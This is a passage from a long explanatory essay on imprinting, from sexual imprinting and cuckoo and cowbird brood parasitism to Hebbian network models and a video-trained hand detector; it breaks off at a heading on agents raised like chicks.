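The first term is the effect of imprinting and the second is the effect of habituation. A familiar bird, with *d* = 0, scores 0.50. The score rises to a peak of about 0.60 at *d* = 1.4, then falls to 0.14 at *d* = 4. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a bird can choose a cousin without having a concept of "cousin".

Bateson argues that evolution favoured this result because close inbreeding brings harmful genes together, while mating with very distantly related animals can break up combinations of genes that work well together. The balance differs between species. Pike, Cornwallis and Griffin (2021) analysed 41 species in *Why don't all animals avoid inbreeding?* and found mechanisms for avoiding relatives only in species whose young suffer from inbreeding.

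### Preferences beyond the parents

An imprinted preference can also shift toward a more extreme version of a parent's trait. Ten Cate and Verzijden (2006), in *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits*, painted the beaks of white zebra finch parents with nail polish. Some young males had an orange-beaked mother and a red-beaked father, and others had the reverse. Once mature, each male met eight females whose beaks matched one of the parents or were a more extreme orange or red. The males sang more to females with their mother's colour than to those with their father's, and most of all to females with an exaggerated version of their mother's colour.

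Psychologists call this peak shift, and it is common when animals learn to respond to one thing and not to something similar. A standard explanation is that the animal learns an attraction centred on one example and an aversion centred on the other, and that both spread to similar things. Put the father's beak colour at 0 on a scale and the mother's at 1, and suppose that the aversion is half as strong as the attraction:

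preference = e^(−(*x* − 1)²/2) − 0.5 × e^(−*x*²/2)

| Beak colour (*x*) | Attraction | Aversion | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (father) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 (mother) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Attraction is highest at the mother's colour but barely changes close to that peak. A small step from the mother's colour, in the direction away from the father's, therefore reduces attraction very little but reduces aversion considerably, so preference is highest beyond the mother's colour, at about 1.3. Further out, the loss of attraction outweighs the reduction in aversion, so the model does not predict that males will prefer ever more extreme beaks.

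Young birds may also learn which features matter from how their parents differ. In *Sexual Preferences of Female Zebra Finches*, researchers painted both parents' beaks red, both orange, or one of each. Daughters later chose males with their father's beak colour if their parents' colours had differed, but not if they had matched. The fathers' beaks were equally visible in both cases, but beak colour distinguished male from female only when the parents' colours differed.

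Peak shift can occur without imprinting. In *Biased Learning of Sexual Signals by Female Bengalese Finches*, Caspani, Fujii and colleagues (2020) trained females to respond to songs with trills of one length and ignore songs with trills of another length. At least some of the females then responded in a way consistent with peak shift. The same effect could occur in the predictor in Byrnes's sketch if it learned to give a mother a high score and something similar to her a low one. The bird it scored highest might then be an exaggerated version of the mother.

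### The Westermarck effect

In *The History of Human Marriage* (1891), the Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together tend not to be sexually attracted to each other. Finches use much the same cue, who is close by in early life, to learn what kind of bird to court, whereas people seem to use it to learn which individuals not to desire. Both processes can go wrong when the early companions are not the relatives they would normally be.

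Taiwanese marriages provide some of the most detailed evidence. When Japan controlled the island in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, its officials recorded everyone's births, marriages and deaths. In the usual "major" form of marriage, the couple first met as adolescents. In a "minor" marriage, the husband's family adopted his future wife as a young girl and raised the two together. Bateson reports that minor marriages produced fewer children than major ones and had more divorce and infidelity.

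Minor marriages might have had other disadvantages, such as poverty or unkind treatment of the adopted girl, so comparing wives within minor marriages by their age at arrival gives better evidence. Wives who had joined the family before they were three had lower fertility than those who had joined later. Bateson cautions that this does not prove the learning ends at three. From about that age, children play less with the opposite sex, especially with children they do not know well, so a boy may treat a girl who arrives later as a stranger.

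Children in Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, grew up in same-age groups and rarely married within them. In 1971, the sociologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tried to identify the cues people use to recognize siblings. They asked people how much they helped each sibling, how they felt about the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other siblings. People who had seen their mother caring for a newborn sibling tended to be more helpful and more averse to incest, and the number of years they had lived together made little further difference. Younger siblings cannot have seen an older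 sibling as a newborn, and for them, more years of living together predicted more help and stronger aversion. People may therefore use the more reliable cue when it is available and a weaker one otherwise.

Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai challenged the kibbutz evidence in 2009. They interviewed 60 people who grew up in kibbutzim and found that many remembered being attracted to members of their own group, while few described any aversion. They argued that social pressure within close-knit groups helps explain why so few couples formed. Memories of adolescence are not very reliable, but Shepher's figures are also limited because they record whom people married, not whom they desired. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel later asked adults from kibbutzim about specific members of their groups, and found that people who had lived together longer felt more sexual aversion towards each other. This suggests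 that growing up together does have an effect, though perhaps a weaker one than the marriage figures imply.

Marriage customs do not complicate the evidence from gorillas. *Multiple mechanisms for inbreeding avoidance used simultaneously in a wild ape* analysed 756 yearly records of how often particular pairs mated. After accounting for age and other factors, mating was less than half as frequent in mother-son pairs, pairs that shared a mother, and pairs in which one had been present in the other's group during the other's infancy. Genetic relatedness had no detectable effect beyond these measures of familiarity, although the researchers could estimate it only roughly.

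## Misimprinting in conservation, in the wild and under brood parasites

When Norwegian researchers placed great tits with blue tit foster parents, most of the returning birds failed to find a mate, but great tits are common, so this did not harm the species. The stakes were higher for whooping cranes, because nearly all those left in the wild belonged to one flock. In 1975, hoping to start a second flock, American and Canadian biologists began putting whooping crane eggs into the nests of sandhill cranes at Grays Lake, a wildlife refuge in Idaho. Sandhill cranes nested there in large numbers, and they could feed the chicks and show them a fairly short migration route.

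### Whooping cranes raised by sandhill cranes

By 1988 the biologists had moved 289 eggs, about three quarters of them from wild nests in Canada and the rest from a captive colony. *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes* describes how the foster parents raised the chicks and led them on migration as planned. Kuyt (1996), in *Reproductive manipulation in the whooping crane Grus americana*, reports that 210 of the eggs hatched but only 85 chicks lived long enough to fly. About 13 birds were still alive in 1991, according to *Population recovery of the whooping crane with emphasis on reintroduction efforts*. The survivors were not breeding, and the egg transfers had ended.

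Crane biologists blamed the failure at Grays Lake on both poor survival and imprinting, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A flock of 13 whooping cranes, scattered among far more sandhill cranes, might have produced few pairs even if every bird had preferred its own species. The programme also had no comparison group of whooping cranes that were raised with their own species and then lived in the same place. Misimprinting is still a likely cause, since cross-fostering has produced it in finches, sheep and great tits. But Grays Lake is weaker evidence of misimprinting than the experiments with control groups.

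### Cranes that courted people

Hand-rearing causes a similar problem. A whooping crane called Tex hatched at the San Antonio Zoo in 1967, and her keepers raised her by hand because of her poor health. According to Journey North, an educational website about migration, she did not meet another whooping crane until she was nearly adult. Keepers then spent years trying to pair her with a male called Canus, but she displayed to the keepers instead and laid no eggs in that time.

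In 1975 Tex moved to the International Crane Foundation in Wisconsin, where its co-founder, the ornithologist George Archibald, courted her by dancing with her. She eventually laid eggs, and with artificial insemination she produced a chick in 1982. Archibald had not raised her, and she was about eight years old when she arrived, so what she had learned as a chick applied to people in general and not just to the people who had fed her.

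Keepers now try to prevent this by controlling what a chick sees. At Patuxent, a federal research centre in Maryland, technicians wore crane costumes whenever they were with a whooping crane chick, starting at hatching. They played it parental calls, taught it to find food and took it to wetlands. Crane keepers also use puppets and mounted crane heads. If cranes share the domestic chick's preference for heads and necks, a puppet may supply the part of a parent that matters most. Other chicks grow up with captive adults of their own species, which makes disguises unnecessary.

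These methods change the examples a chick learns from and leave its way of learning alone. The evidence that they work is encouraging but incomplete. *Population recovery techniques* describes an early release in which 14 hand-reared cranes, set free at five months old, all died within four months, while the only crane in the sample raised by crane parents lived for three years. That comparison relies on a single parent-reared bird and concerns survival, not mate choice. Better evidence comes from costume-reared whooping cranes that biologists released in Wisconsin from 2001 onwards. Some of them paired with each other, and a pair hatched chicks in 2006. But those cranes also grew up with other whooping crane chicks, which may have taught them as much as the costumes did about what a crane looks like.

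### How often it happens without human help

To count misimprinted birds in the wild directly, researchers would have to know who raised each bird and whom it later courted. Hybrids are much easier to count, and misimprinting is one of the standard explanations for them. If a duck lays in the nest of another species, the ducklings may imprint on their foster mother and later mate with members of her species.

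Hunters provide the largest sample. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* uses American hunting surveys to estimate that hunters shot 62,431 hybrids over 14 seasons, compared with about 327 million ducks of the species concerned. That is just under two hybrids per 10,000 ducks. The researchers also examined 116 hybrids to see how many could have come from misimprinting. Only 12 had parent species of which at least one sometimes lays in the other's nests. If all 12 came from misimprinting and the sample was typical, hybrids produced by misimprinting would make up about one duck in 50,000.

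The study favours forced copulation as the explanation for most of the others. Male ducks often force females to mate, especially in species with a long phallus. Among 59 hybrids whose parent species differed greatly in phallus length, 45 had a father from the species with the longer phallus.

However, the estimate of one in 50,000 covers only hybrids that misimprinting produced, and many misimprinted birds may never produce any. In experiments by the ethologist Friedrich Schutz, male ducks of at least five species imprinted on the species they grew up with, and most kept courting it for life despite constant rejection. Females mated with their own species regardless of which species had raised them. A misimprinted male therefore courts females that have an inborn preference for males of their own species and usually have plenty to choose from, so he may never breed.

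An experiment on geese shows how large this undercount could be. Fabricius put greylag goose eggs in the nests of Canada geese (described in Ottenburghs, van Hooft and colleagues, 2016, *Hybridization in geese*). All 16 females and 14 of the 19 males later paired with greylags, and the other five males paired with Canada geese. So there was one mixed pair for every seven birds raised by the wrong species. The males that paired with greylags may also have misimprinted, because some of them took a Canada goose as their next partner when the first one died or disappeared.

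Ottenburghs and colleagues think that eggs laid in the wrong nest are a more important source of hybrids in geese than forced copulation, because male geese stay with their mates and guard them. In Britain, hybrids between Canada geese and greylags made up 0.33% of the two species' population in 1991 and 0.11% in 2000. But people have disturbed these populations. They introduced the Canada goose to Britain, and birds that escape from captivity, where hybrids are common, add to the number of hybrids in the wild.

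The way people report hybrids makes misimprinting look more common in some respects and less common in others. Ottenburghs and colleagues quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who observed that some collectors specialised in hybrids because of their "scarcity value". Each such find can add to the lists of species that have ever hybridised, which now include more than 60% of waterfowl species, although individual hybrids are rare. But American hunters who recognise a hybrid often have it stuffed instead of sending its wing to the survey, and they seldom recognise hybrids between redheads and their close relatives. The sample is therefore poorest for redheads, in which misimprinting is most plausible because they often lay in other ducks' nests.

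Comparisons between species can go wrong too. An earlier analysis of European waterfowl by Christoph Randler linked hybrids to mixed broods, but it recorded only whether two species had ever hybridised. *Rape and the prevalence of hybrids in broadly sympatric species* points out that the analysis therefore gave more than 800 reported hybrids between the common pochard and the tufted duck the same weight as a single report of any other cross.

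Stories about hand-reared birds have a similar bias. A crane that dances with an ornithologist becomes well known, but few people hear about a hand-reared bird that later courts its own species. Such stories show that misimprinting can last for many years, but not what share of hand-reared birds it affects.

### Why cuckoo hosts do not learn their chicks

In most of these cases, nobody benefits when a bird learns from the wrong example. Brood parasites do benefit, because they rely on other species, called hosts, to raise their young. A host can make a harmful mistake if it learns what its own offspring look like from a nest that contains a parasite's young.

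The common cuckoo is an extreme case. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female removes one egg from a nest and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. The cuckoo usually hatches first. Within hours, while still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about five weeks, by which time it may weigh six times as much as they do. Many of these hosts throw out an egg that looks slightly wrong, yet they accept a chick that looks nothing like their own.

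In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation for why cuckoo hosts don't learn to recognise their own chicks. Hosts learn to recognise their eggs from the first clutch they lay. If they learned to recognise chicks in the same way, a pair whose first brood was a cuckoo would imprint on it and reject their own young from then on. Lotem's model showed that this harm could outweigh the benefit of recognising a cuckoo.

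A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a host breeds three times, each nest has a 20% chance of being taken over by a cuckoo, and a nest without a cuckoo produces four young. A host that accepts every chick gets four young from each nest without a cuckoo and none from the others. A host that learns from its first brood can later abandon a cuckoo chick and try again. By then its own eggs are gone and it is late in the season, so suppose it gains one chick on average. The table shows how many young each host can expect from its second and third broods together.

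| First brood | Probability | Host that accepts every chick | Host that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own young | 80% | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A cuckoo | 20% | 6.4 | 0 |
| Average | | 6.4 | 5.4 |

A host that learns to recognise its chicks and a host that accepts every chick do equally well in the first brood. In later broods, learning usually helps a little, but in the remaining cases it is disastrous, so accepting every chick is better overall.

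The result does not depend on how common cuckoos are. Let *p* be the probability of a cuckoo, *V* the number of young in a good brood, and *b* the number that a host gains by rejecting a cuckoo chick. Learning helps in a later brood if the first brood was the host's own and the later one is a cuckoo, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*. It does harm if the first was a cuckoo and the later one is the host's own, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The two are equally likely, so for each later brood

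expected gain from learning = *p*(1 − *p*)(*b* − *V*)

This is positive only if *b* is greater than *V*, meaning that getting rid of a cuckoo is worth more than a whole normal brood. That is never true for a host that loses all its eggs before it can identify the cuckoo.

Learning can, however, help a host without comparable harm if the parasite grows up alongside the host's own chicks. A host whose first brood is mixed learns both kinds and accepts both later, which leaves it no worse off than a host that never learned. If the first brood contains only the host's own young, the host can later reject a parasite and save some of its brood. The same applies to learning to recognize eggs, because a cuckoo's egg lies among the host's own until it hatches.

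Evidence on eggs fits this account well. In *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) repeatedly put the same type of foreign egg in the nests of great reed warblers. First-time breeders accepted the eggs, while older birds discriminated against them.

Davies shows that recognition can be costly even for a bird that has learned the right eggs. When a cuckoo egg closely resembles a reed warbler's own, a warbler that tries to remove it picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. Davies and his colleagues estimated the average number of eggs that a pair would have left to raise:

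| | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg present |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all eggs | 4 | 0 |
| Reject an odd egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting eggs benefits the warblers only if cuckoos visit more than about 19% of nests. Cuckoos visited 22% of nests at the researchers' fenland sites in 1985 but 9% a year later, and the figure for Britain as a whole was 6%. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs, but they rejected 56% when the researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. They seem to use the sight of a cuckoo, a second and more obvious sign of danger, to decide when to apply their learned standard.

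Evidence on chicks is more mixed. Lotem's argument predicts that hosts should learn to recognise chicks when the parasite grows up with their own. According to Lawes and Marthews (2003), in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings … be favored?*, such hosts generally do not reject parasite chicks either. Some hosts do eject them, however, and *Ejecting chick cheats* objects to Lotem's assumption that a first-time breeder could not reject a parasite. In many species, first-year birds often do. His conclusion applies only to learned recognition, so a host with an inborn way to detect a strange chick could avoid the problem.

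American coots lay in each other's nests, but they have a safer way to learn which chicks are their own. They use the first chick to hatch as the standard for judging the rest. This test is crude, but it works because a parasitic egg usually arrives after the host has begun to lay, so the first chick is normally the host's own. When experimenters arranged for a foreign chick to hatch first, the coots discriminated against their own young.

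### Redheads raised by canvasbacks

The parasite's young face the opposite problem, because the adults that feed them are always the wrong species. In one area observed for 12 years, for example, redheads, a North American duck, laid in 57% of canvasback nests, averaging about three eggs in each. Most brood parasites can't raise their own young, but some redheads also nest normally, so a redhead duckling may be raised by either a redhead or a canvasback.

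Sorenson, Hauber and Derrickson (2010) tested experimentally whether this upbringing affects whom redheads court. In *Duck Confusion* (2010), a Science Update radio broadcast, Mike Sorenson explained that a male who grows up with females of the other species and can choose between the two species the following spring "will very actively court and pursue" the kind he grew up with. Male redheads, at least, therefore appear to have no reliable inborn protection against imprinting on their hosts.

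Hybrids between redheads and canvasbacks are extremely rare in the wild, according to Ducks Unlimited's *Understanding Waterfowl*, even though many redheads hatch in canvasback nests. Sorenson and his colleagues suggested that differences in habitat and the female canvasbacks' lack of interest may help explain this. Ducks Unlimited adds that Mark Mattson found in the 1970s that young redheads imprint on sounds later than usual. If they learn what a duck sounds like after leaving their foster mother, this might correct what they learned by sight. The biology blog Denim and Tweed raises the simpler possibility that a small captive group does not reproduce the social life of a wild population.

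Rejection by canvasbacks would explain why hybrids are rare, but not how a misimprinted male redhead comes to court redheads. He may never do so, or his first courtship may change his preference, as it did in some of the cross-fostered zebra finches. We can't tell which is true from the rarity of hybrids, because a male that canvasbacks always reject leaves no more hybrids than one that switches to courting redheads.

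### The cowbird's password

Every brown-headed cowbird in North America hatches in the nest of another species, so the young cannot rely on having a mother of their own kind. They still join cowbird flocks soon after they become independent. Cowbirds learn a good deal, including songs, so something must determine whom they learn from. Biologists once assumed that brood parasites must recognise their species purely by instinct.

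In 2001 Mark Hauber and colleagues proposed that a young cowbird waits for a "password", a signal that only its own species gives and that it recognises without learning. It then learns what the bird giving the signal looks and sounds like. Their candidate for the password was the chatter call, which is the only call female cowbirds make and which males use occasionally. Cowbirds make it even if they have never met another cowbird, and it does not vary from place to place.

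Hauber and colleagues found that six-day-old nestlings begged more often when they heard chatter than when they heard other birds. Fledglings, including hand-reared ones, were also quicker or more likely to approach the chatter. The result seems to extend to the shiny cowbird, a close relative in South America. In *Preferential Begging Responses of Shiny Cowbirds to the Conspecific Chatter Call* (2022), researchers took six-day-old chicks from nests in Argentina, fed them, waited 40 minutes and played them three kinds of call. The table gives the share that begged in response to each.

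| Chick | Chatter call | Call of the host species |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird from a mockingbird nest | 76% | 7% |
| Cowbird from a wren nest | 65% | 50% |
| Wren | 17% | 48% |

None of the chicks begged at the call of a saffron finch, a common local bird that was not their host, so the cowbirds were not responding to just any sound. The two groups of cowbirds probably differed because of what they had learned. Wrens call when they arrive with food, while mockingbirds arrive silently, so only the chicks in wren nests had reason to associate their host's call with a meal. An inborn response to chatter therefore does not stop a young cowbird from learning about its hosts.

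These experiments show that chatter attracts young cowbirds, but the password hypothesis also requires it to change what they learn. Louder and colleagues (2019), in *An acoustic password enhances auditory learning in juvenile brood parasitic cowbirds*, tested this by playing songs together with chatter calls to young birds that had no experience of song. Males learned to produce these songs better, and in females the songs triggered the pattern of brain gene activity that accompanies a familiar song. The pairing worked even when the song belonged to another species.

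That last result is the most informative, because a bird that recognised cowbird song by instinct would have gained nothing from hearing chatter with the song of a different species. The call seems to mark whatever accompanies it as worth learning, as a seed detector should. This evidence is more direct than most of what researchers have found in domestic chicks, where a preference for heads may only bring the chick closer to the hen. Chatter might still work by making the bird more alert, but an inborn response would still be selecting what the bird learns. In Inside Science, the animal behaviourist David White says he was sceptical of the password hypothesis for nearly two decades, until this experiment and some of his own findings persuaded him.

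### Other ways to find one's own kind

A young cowbird always has itself as a correct example of its species. It could learn the colour of its own feathers and look for birds that match. Hauber and colleagues tested this in 2000 by dyeing the feathers of hand-reared cowbirds, and the birds' social preferences changed by the time they were two months old. Hauber (2002), in *First contact*, takes this as evidence that cowbirds compare others with themselves, since a fixed inborn picture of a cowbird would not change with the dye.

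A young female cowbird who looked only for birds like herself would recognise other young cowbirds and adult females, but not the males she should eventually mate with. Adult males are glossy black with a brown head, whereas females and young birds are a dull greyish brown. Self-matching might still bring her into a flock, where she could learn to recognise adult males.

Adult cowbirds may also approach the young first. Hauber played chatter near the nests of eastern phoebes and found that female cowbirds were predictably present around young cowbirds that had recently left the nest. In the laboratory, adult cowbirds preferred to be near young cowbirds rather than adult hosts, and hand-reared young that had never met a cowbird spent more time near female cowbirds than near hosts. The young birds' preference is hard to interpret because the hosts were more often aggressive, so the young may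 just have been avoiding aggression.

The timing of learning could also protect brood parasites from misimprinting. In 1959 Dilger and Johnsgard suggested that a brood parasite's sensitive period might not begin until it meets its own species. This is close to the password hypothesis, but some signal would still have to start the sensitive period, and they did not say what it was.

The explanations are compatible, and the evidence for cowbirds supports several of them. A call could bring a young bird to the right flock and mark which songs to learn, while its own plumage helped it to recognise companions by sight, so it is hard to say how much the password contributes in nature. The song experiment shows what chatter can do when researchers pair it with a recording. It is less certain whether a wild cowbird learns what its species looks like in the same way.

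Some brood parasites make use of imprinting on their hosts. Male indigobirds, which are African finches, imitate the song of the species that raised them, and females prefer males that sing the song of the species that raised the females. Birds raised by the same host species can therefore find each other. Ornithologists have long supposed that female cuckoos also imprint on their hosts, which would lead them to lay in nests of the same species. But as of 1999, Davies knew of no field evidence for this, and the one test on captive cuckoos had found none either.

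### What a more selective detector changes

A cowbird that attached itself to the first moving thing it saw would imprint on a warbler or a wren. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a young cowbird sees its hosts at 900 moments and other cowbirds at 20. A movement detector that fires 90% of the time for either would mark 828 moments for learning, and 810 of them would show a host. A chatter detector might mark only 13 moments, but 12 of them would show cowbirds. The other would show a host, and the detector would have fired because a cowbird happened to call nearby.

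The password detector misses far more opportunities to learn, but it gives the learner much better examples. In the earlier duckling example, more experience did not help because the detector fired during most of the moments with a rival. Chatter avoids this problem because the hosts can be in view all day without becoming the target, as long as they do not make the call.

Waiting for a password also changes what happens when the right example is absent. A duckling that hatches in an incubator soon attaches itself to a box or a person, because either can trigger its detector. A cowbird that waits for chatter, its password, should learn nothing about its species until it hears the call. It can then start late, whereas the duckling has to undo an attachment or add a second one. In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, learning is possible only for a fixed number of hours after hatching, so a bird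 that hears no password in that time would never learn. Cowbirds need a sensitive period that can begin when they hear chatter, or one that lasts long enough for them to hear it.

This design does not check whether the example paired with the call is really a cowbird. When Louder and colleagues paired the call with another species' song, the birds learned the wrong song, just as a duckling imprints on a box. The design is reliable in nature because female cowbirds make the call by instinct and other species do not. It requires both the call and the response to it to evolve, which is more than a bird needs to follow anything that moves.

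Ducks and chickens use sound in a similar but less exclusive way. Spalding's chicks and Lorenz's mallards both responded to a mother's call, but domestic chicks also imprint on silent boxes, so they do not need a call. A duckling may not have time for a stricter test, since it can walk within a day and has to follow someone at once. A cowbird has more time, because its hosts feed it whether or not it knows what species it is. Young shiny cowbirds stay with their foster parents for 30 to 40 days after leaving the nest before joining a flock of their own.

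## Computer models and artificial agents that imprint

The cowbird experiments show that an inborn response can change what a bird learns, but they don't show how its brain makes the change. In a computer model, researchers write the learning rule and can check whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Two networks of simulated nerve cells, both published in 1994, reproduce much of what chicks do, including a sensitive period that ends without a timer.

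### A sensitive period without a timer

Both networks use Hebbian learning, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The usual summary is that "units that fire together, wire together". A unit is a simplified nerve cell, which receives signals from other units through links of varying strength. Munakata and Pfaffly (2004), in *Hebbian learning and development*, give a common version of the rule:

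change in *w* = *ε* × *r* × (*s* − *w*)

Here *w* is the strength of a link, *s* is the activity of the sending unit, *r* is the activity of the receiving unit, and *ε* is the learning rate. When the receiving unit is active, its links from active senders move towards 1 and its links from silent senders move towards 0. When the receiving unit is silent, *r* is zero, so none of its links change.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can close a sensitive period. Suppose a unit in a simulated chick has one link that carries signals from a red box and another from a blue cylinder. Both links start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and an object makes the unit fire if its link is stronger than 0.2. The chick then sees the red box repeatedly.

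| Exposures to the red box | Red link | Blue link | Would the blue cylinder make the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | No |

If the cylinder replaces the box after five exposures, it still makes the unit fire, so the blue link recovers. Twelve exposures later, the unit no longer responds to the box. But if the cylinder replaces the box after nine exposures, the unit doesn't fire. Its links then stay the same however long the cylinder is shown, even though the learning rule has not changed.

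O'Reilly and Johnson (1994), in *Object Recognition and Sensitive Periods*, built a network of many units that inhibit one another. The longer the first object is in view, the more units become tuned to it. After a short first exposure, a second object can reverse the network's preference, though the network retains some recognition of the first. After a long first exposure, Munakata and Pfaffly report, no amount of exposure to a second object changes the preference. Chicks in reversal experiments have been more flexible, perhaps because they had not spent long enough with the first object.

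Units in this network also stay active for a moment after they fire. When an object moves, a unit that responded to it in one place is still active when the image reaches the next place, so the rule links both places to the same unit. The network can then recognise the object wherever it appears. For the same reason, it tends to merge two objects that alternate quickly, as some chicks seem to do.

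McCabe notes that the responses of this network's units were unstable early in training, and that recordings from the IMM, the forebrain region that chicks need for imprinting, show similar instability shortly after imprinting. This similarity is one piece of evidence for the network.

The rule also suggests a way to reopen a learning period that has closed. Adults who grew up speaking Japanese often cannot hear the difference between English "r" and "l". In a Hebbian model, a network that learned one blended sound early on responds to both English sounds with the same units, and further practice strengthens that response. Exaggerating the two sounds can activate different units, and a teacher can then gradually make the sounds more natural. This worked with Japanese speakers in a 2002 experiment. But telling learners when they were wrong also helped, even with ordinary sounds. A purely Hebbian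 rule does not readily explain that result.

Chicks don't fit the rule perfectly either. Most lose the ability to imprint even when kept in the dark with no object to learn about, so some kind of timer probably works alongside the learning rule.

### How a learned unit takes control of following

*Is imprinting such a special case?*, a paper from 1990, distinguished two changes in an animal that imprints: it forms an internal representation of the familiar object, and that representation then captures the systems that control filial behaviour. The paper suggested that this capture probably also produces the sensitive period. Three decades later, Cannell and Byrnes described this kind of capture as a drive becoming tied to a learned concept.

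The other 1994 network, by Patrick Bateson and Gabriel Horn, shows how such a capture could work. McCabe describes its three layers of modules. Analysis modules respond to features such as colour, size and shape. Recognition modules start with no fixed meaning, and each has a link from every analysis module. Executive modules produce approach or withdrawal.

Before training, the activity of the recognition modules fluctuates at random. When a red box first appears, one of them happens to be more active than the others. It comes to respond to the signals from the box and suppresses the other modules, and its link to the approach module strengthens because both are active together. Bateson and Horn did not have to decide in advance which module would represent the box, so their network solves a small version of the pointing problem. This works because every recognition module already has a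 link to the executive layer. Such links are easy to build in for a handful of modules, but a brain might not have one from every place where a concept could form.

The same learning rule allows the network to keep up with gradual changes. If a hen loses some feathers, her other features still activate the recognition module, which strengthens its links to whatever is new about her and weakens its links to what has gone. If all her features changed at once, the module would not activate and would learn nothing. An imprinted network can therefore ignore a new object but go on learning about the old one, whereas in Byrnes's sketch a single switch ends both kinds of learning. The same rule could also shift the network's attachment from a hen to a box through a long series of small changes.

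In their model, Bateson and Horn made the strengthening of links four times as powerful as the weakening. This ratio is close to the 4.3 estimated from chicks, but that estimate assumes that the model is correct.

Neither network explains much about the inborn detector. Hadden points out that O'Reilly and Johnson left the preference for heads and necks out of their model. Bateson and Horn represented a hen with inputs of 1 and a box with inputs of 0.6, so their untrained network responded more strongly to the hen only because its inputs were larger.

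Hadden's own network has a separate head-and-neck detector. She trained ten copies on a picture of a box, and their preferences changed in the same direction as those of chicks. For example, if the detector was active before training, training reduced the preference for the head and increased that for the box over a cylinder. But the preference for heads appeared quickly in the network and then faded, while in chicks it grows over about five hours. Hadden had also not yet shown that her network had a sensitive period.

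None of these networks shows that chicks use the same mechanism, because their designers could adjust the settings until the behaviour looked right. The two 1994 networks are built differently, but in both the sensitive period ends through learning, so this behaviour alone cannot show which network is closer to a real chick.

### From things that move objects to hands and gaze

Hadden's pictures were six by six pixels. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, used about 65 minutes of real video to test whether a model could learn a much richer concept by starting from a crude detector. They wanted to explain how babies learn to recognise hands, which are small, constantly change shape and seldom stand out from their surroundings.

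Their seed detector responds to "mover" events, in which something moving touches something still and changes it. The program learns in four steps:

1. It divides each video frame into small cells and looks for one that is still for at least two seconds, has motion enter and leave within a second, and is then still again but looks different. A hand that takes a cup from a table causes this pattern. Someone who merely walks past does not, because the cell looks the same afterwards.
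2. It cuts out the area around each event and tracks it for two seconds. It uses 2,500 of the resulting images as examples of hands, and 2,500 images from nearby areas as examples of other things. About 65% of the supposed hands really are hands.
3. It trains a standard image classifier on these examples. At this stage, 97% of the things that the classifier identifies as hands are hands, but it finds only 2% of the hands in the test videos. Most of the hands in its training examples were grasping something.
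4. It tracks the hands it has found, which gives it images of them in new positions. It also learns where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. A hand that it recognises by appearance can teach it a new arm position, and a familiar arm position can teach it a new appearance.

After three rounds of the last step, the program performed almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

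Ullman and colleagues also tried replacing the mover detector with other ways of choosing examples. The table shows how many of the 2,500 examples from each method contained hands.

| Examples chosen | Share with hands |
|---|---|
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Regions with fast motion | 16.8% |
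| Mover events | 64.7% |

The general methods for finding objects or striking regions picked out too few hands to train a classifier. Fast motion picked out enough, but when the researchers set the resulting classifier to find 2% of the hands, only 27% of its detections were correct, compared with 91% for a classifier trained on mover events from the same videos. A classifier trained on images of a person's own moving hands, filmed from near the head, was right only about 15% of the time on other people's freely moving hands.

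This is the most direct demonstration that a crude detector can train a better one. About a third of the mover examples were wrong, yet the classifier made few mistakes. If the wrong examples had little in common, this fits the earlier calculation about the duckling, in which scattered errors do little harm. But fast motion probably picked out arms, legs and clothing repeatedly, and a classifier would learn those too. The jump from 65% to 97% exaggerates the improvement, since the higher figure covers only the few hands that the classifier was surest about.

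The program learned the direction of a person's gaze from the same events. People tend to look at an object just as they reach for it, so each time the program detected a mover event, it found the person's face and recorded the direction from the face to the event. To judge a new face, it found the ten most similar faces in its records and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches. It was nearly as accurate as two human observers who saw the same face images, and it had never seen the people in the test.

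In the experiment, the program learned about both hands and gaze from mover events. The Asterisk essay on Byrnes instead describes a chain in which the program learns about hands and then uses them to learn about gaze. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem for Cannell's idea that one learned concept can help to locate a more abstract one.

To help the detector, the researchers also gave the program a ready-made face detector, a way to track moving things and an existing method for finding hands from other body parts. They argue that babies have similar abilities at the relevant age. The videos helped too, because many showed actors handling objects in front of a fixed camera, so hands were most of what moved. Ullman and colleagues predict that if infants often saw a mechanical device move objects, they would come to expect it to behave like a hand, much as a duckling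 can imprint on a box.

The program learned to recognise hands, but it had no drive that could become tied to them. This result supports the part of Cannell's and Byrnes's proposals in which a crude detector selects a concept, but it does not show whether a value would attach to that concept and stay attached.

### Agents raised like chicks

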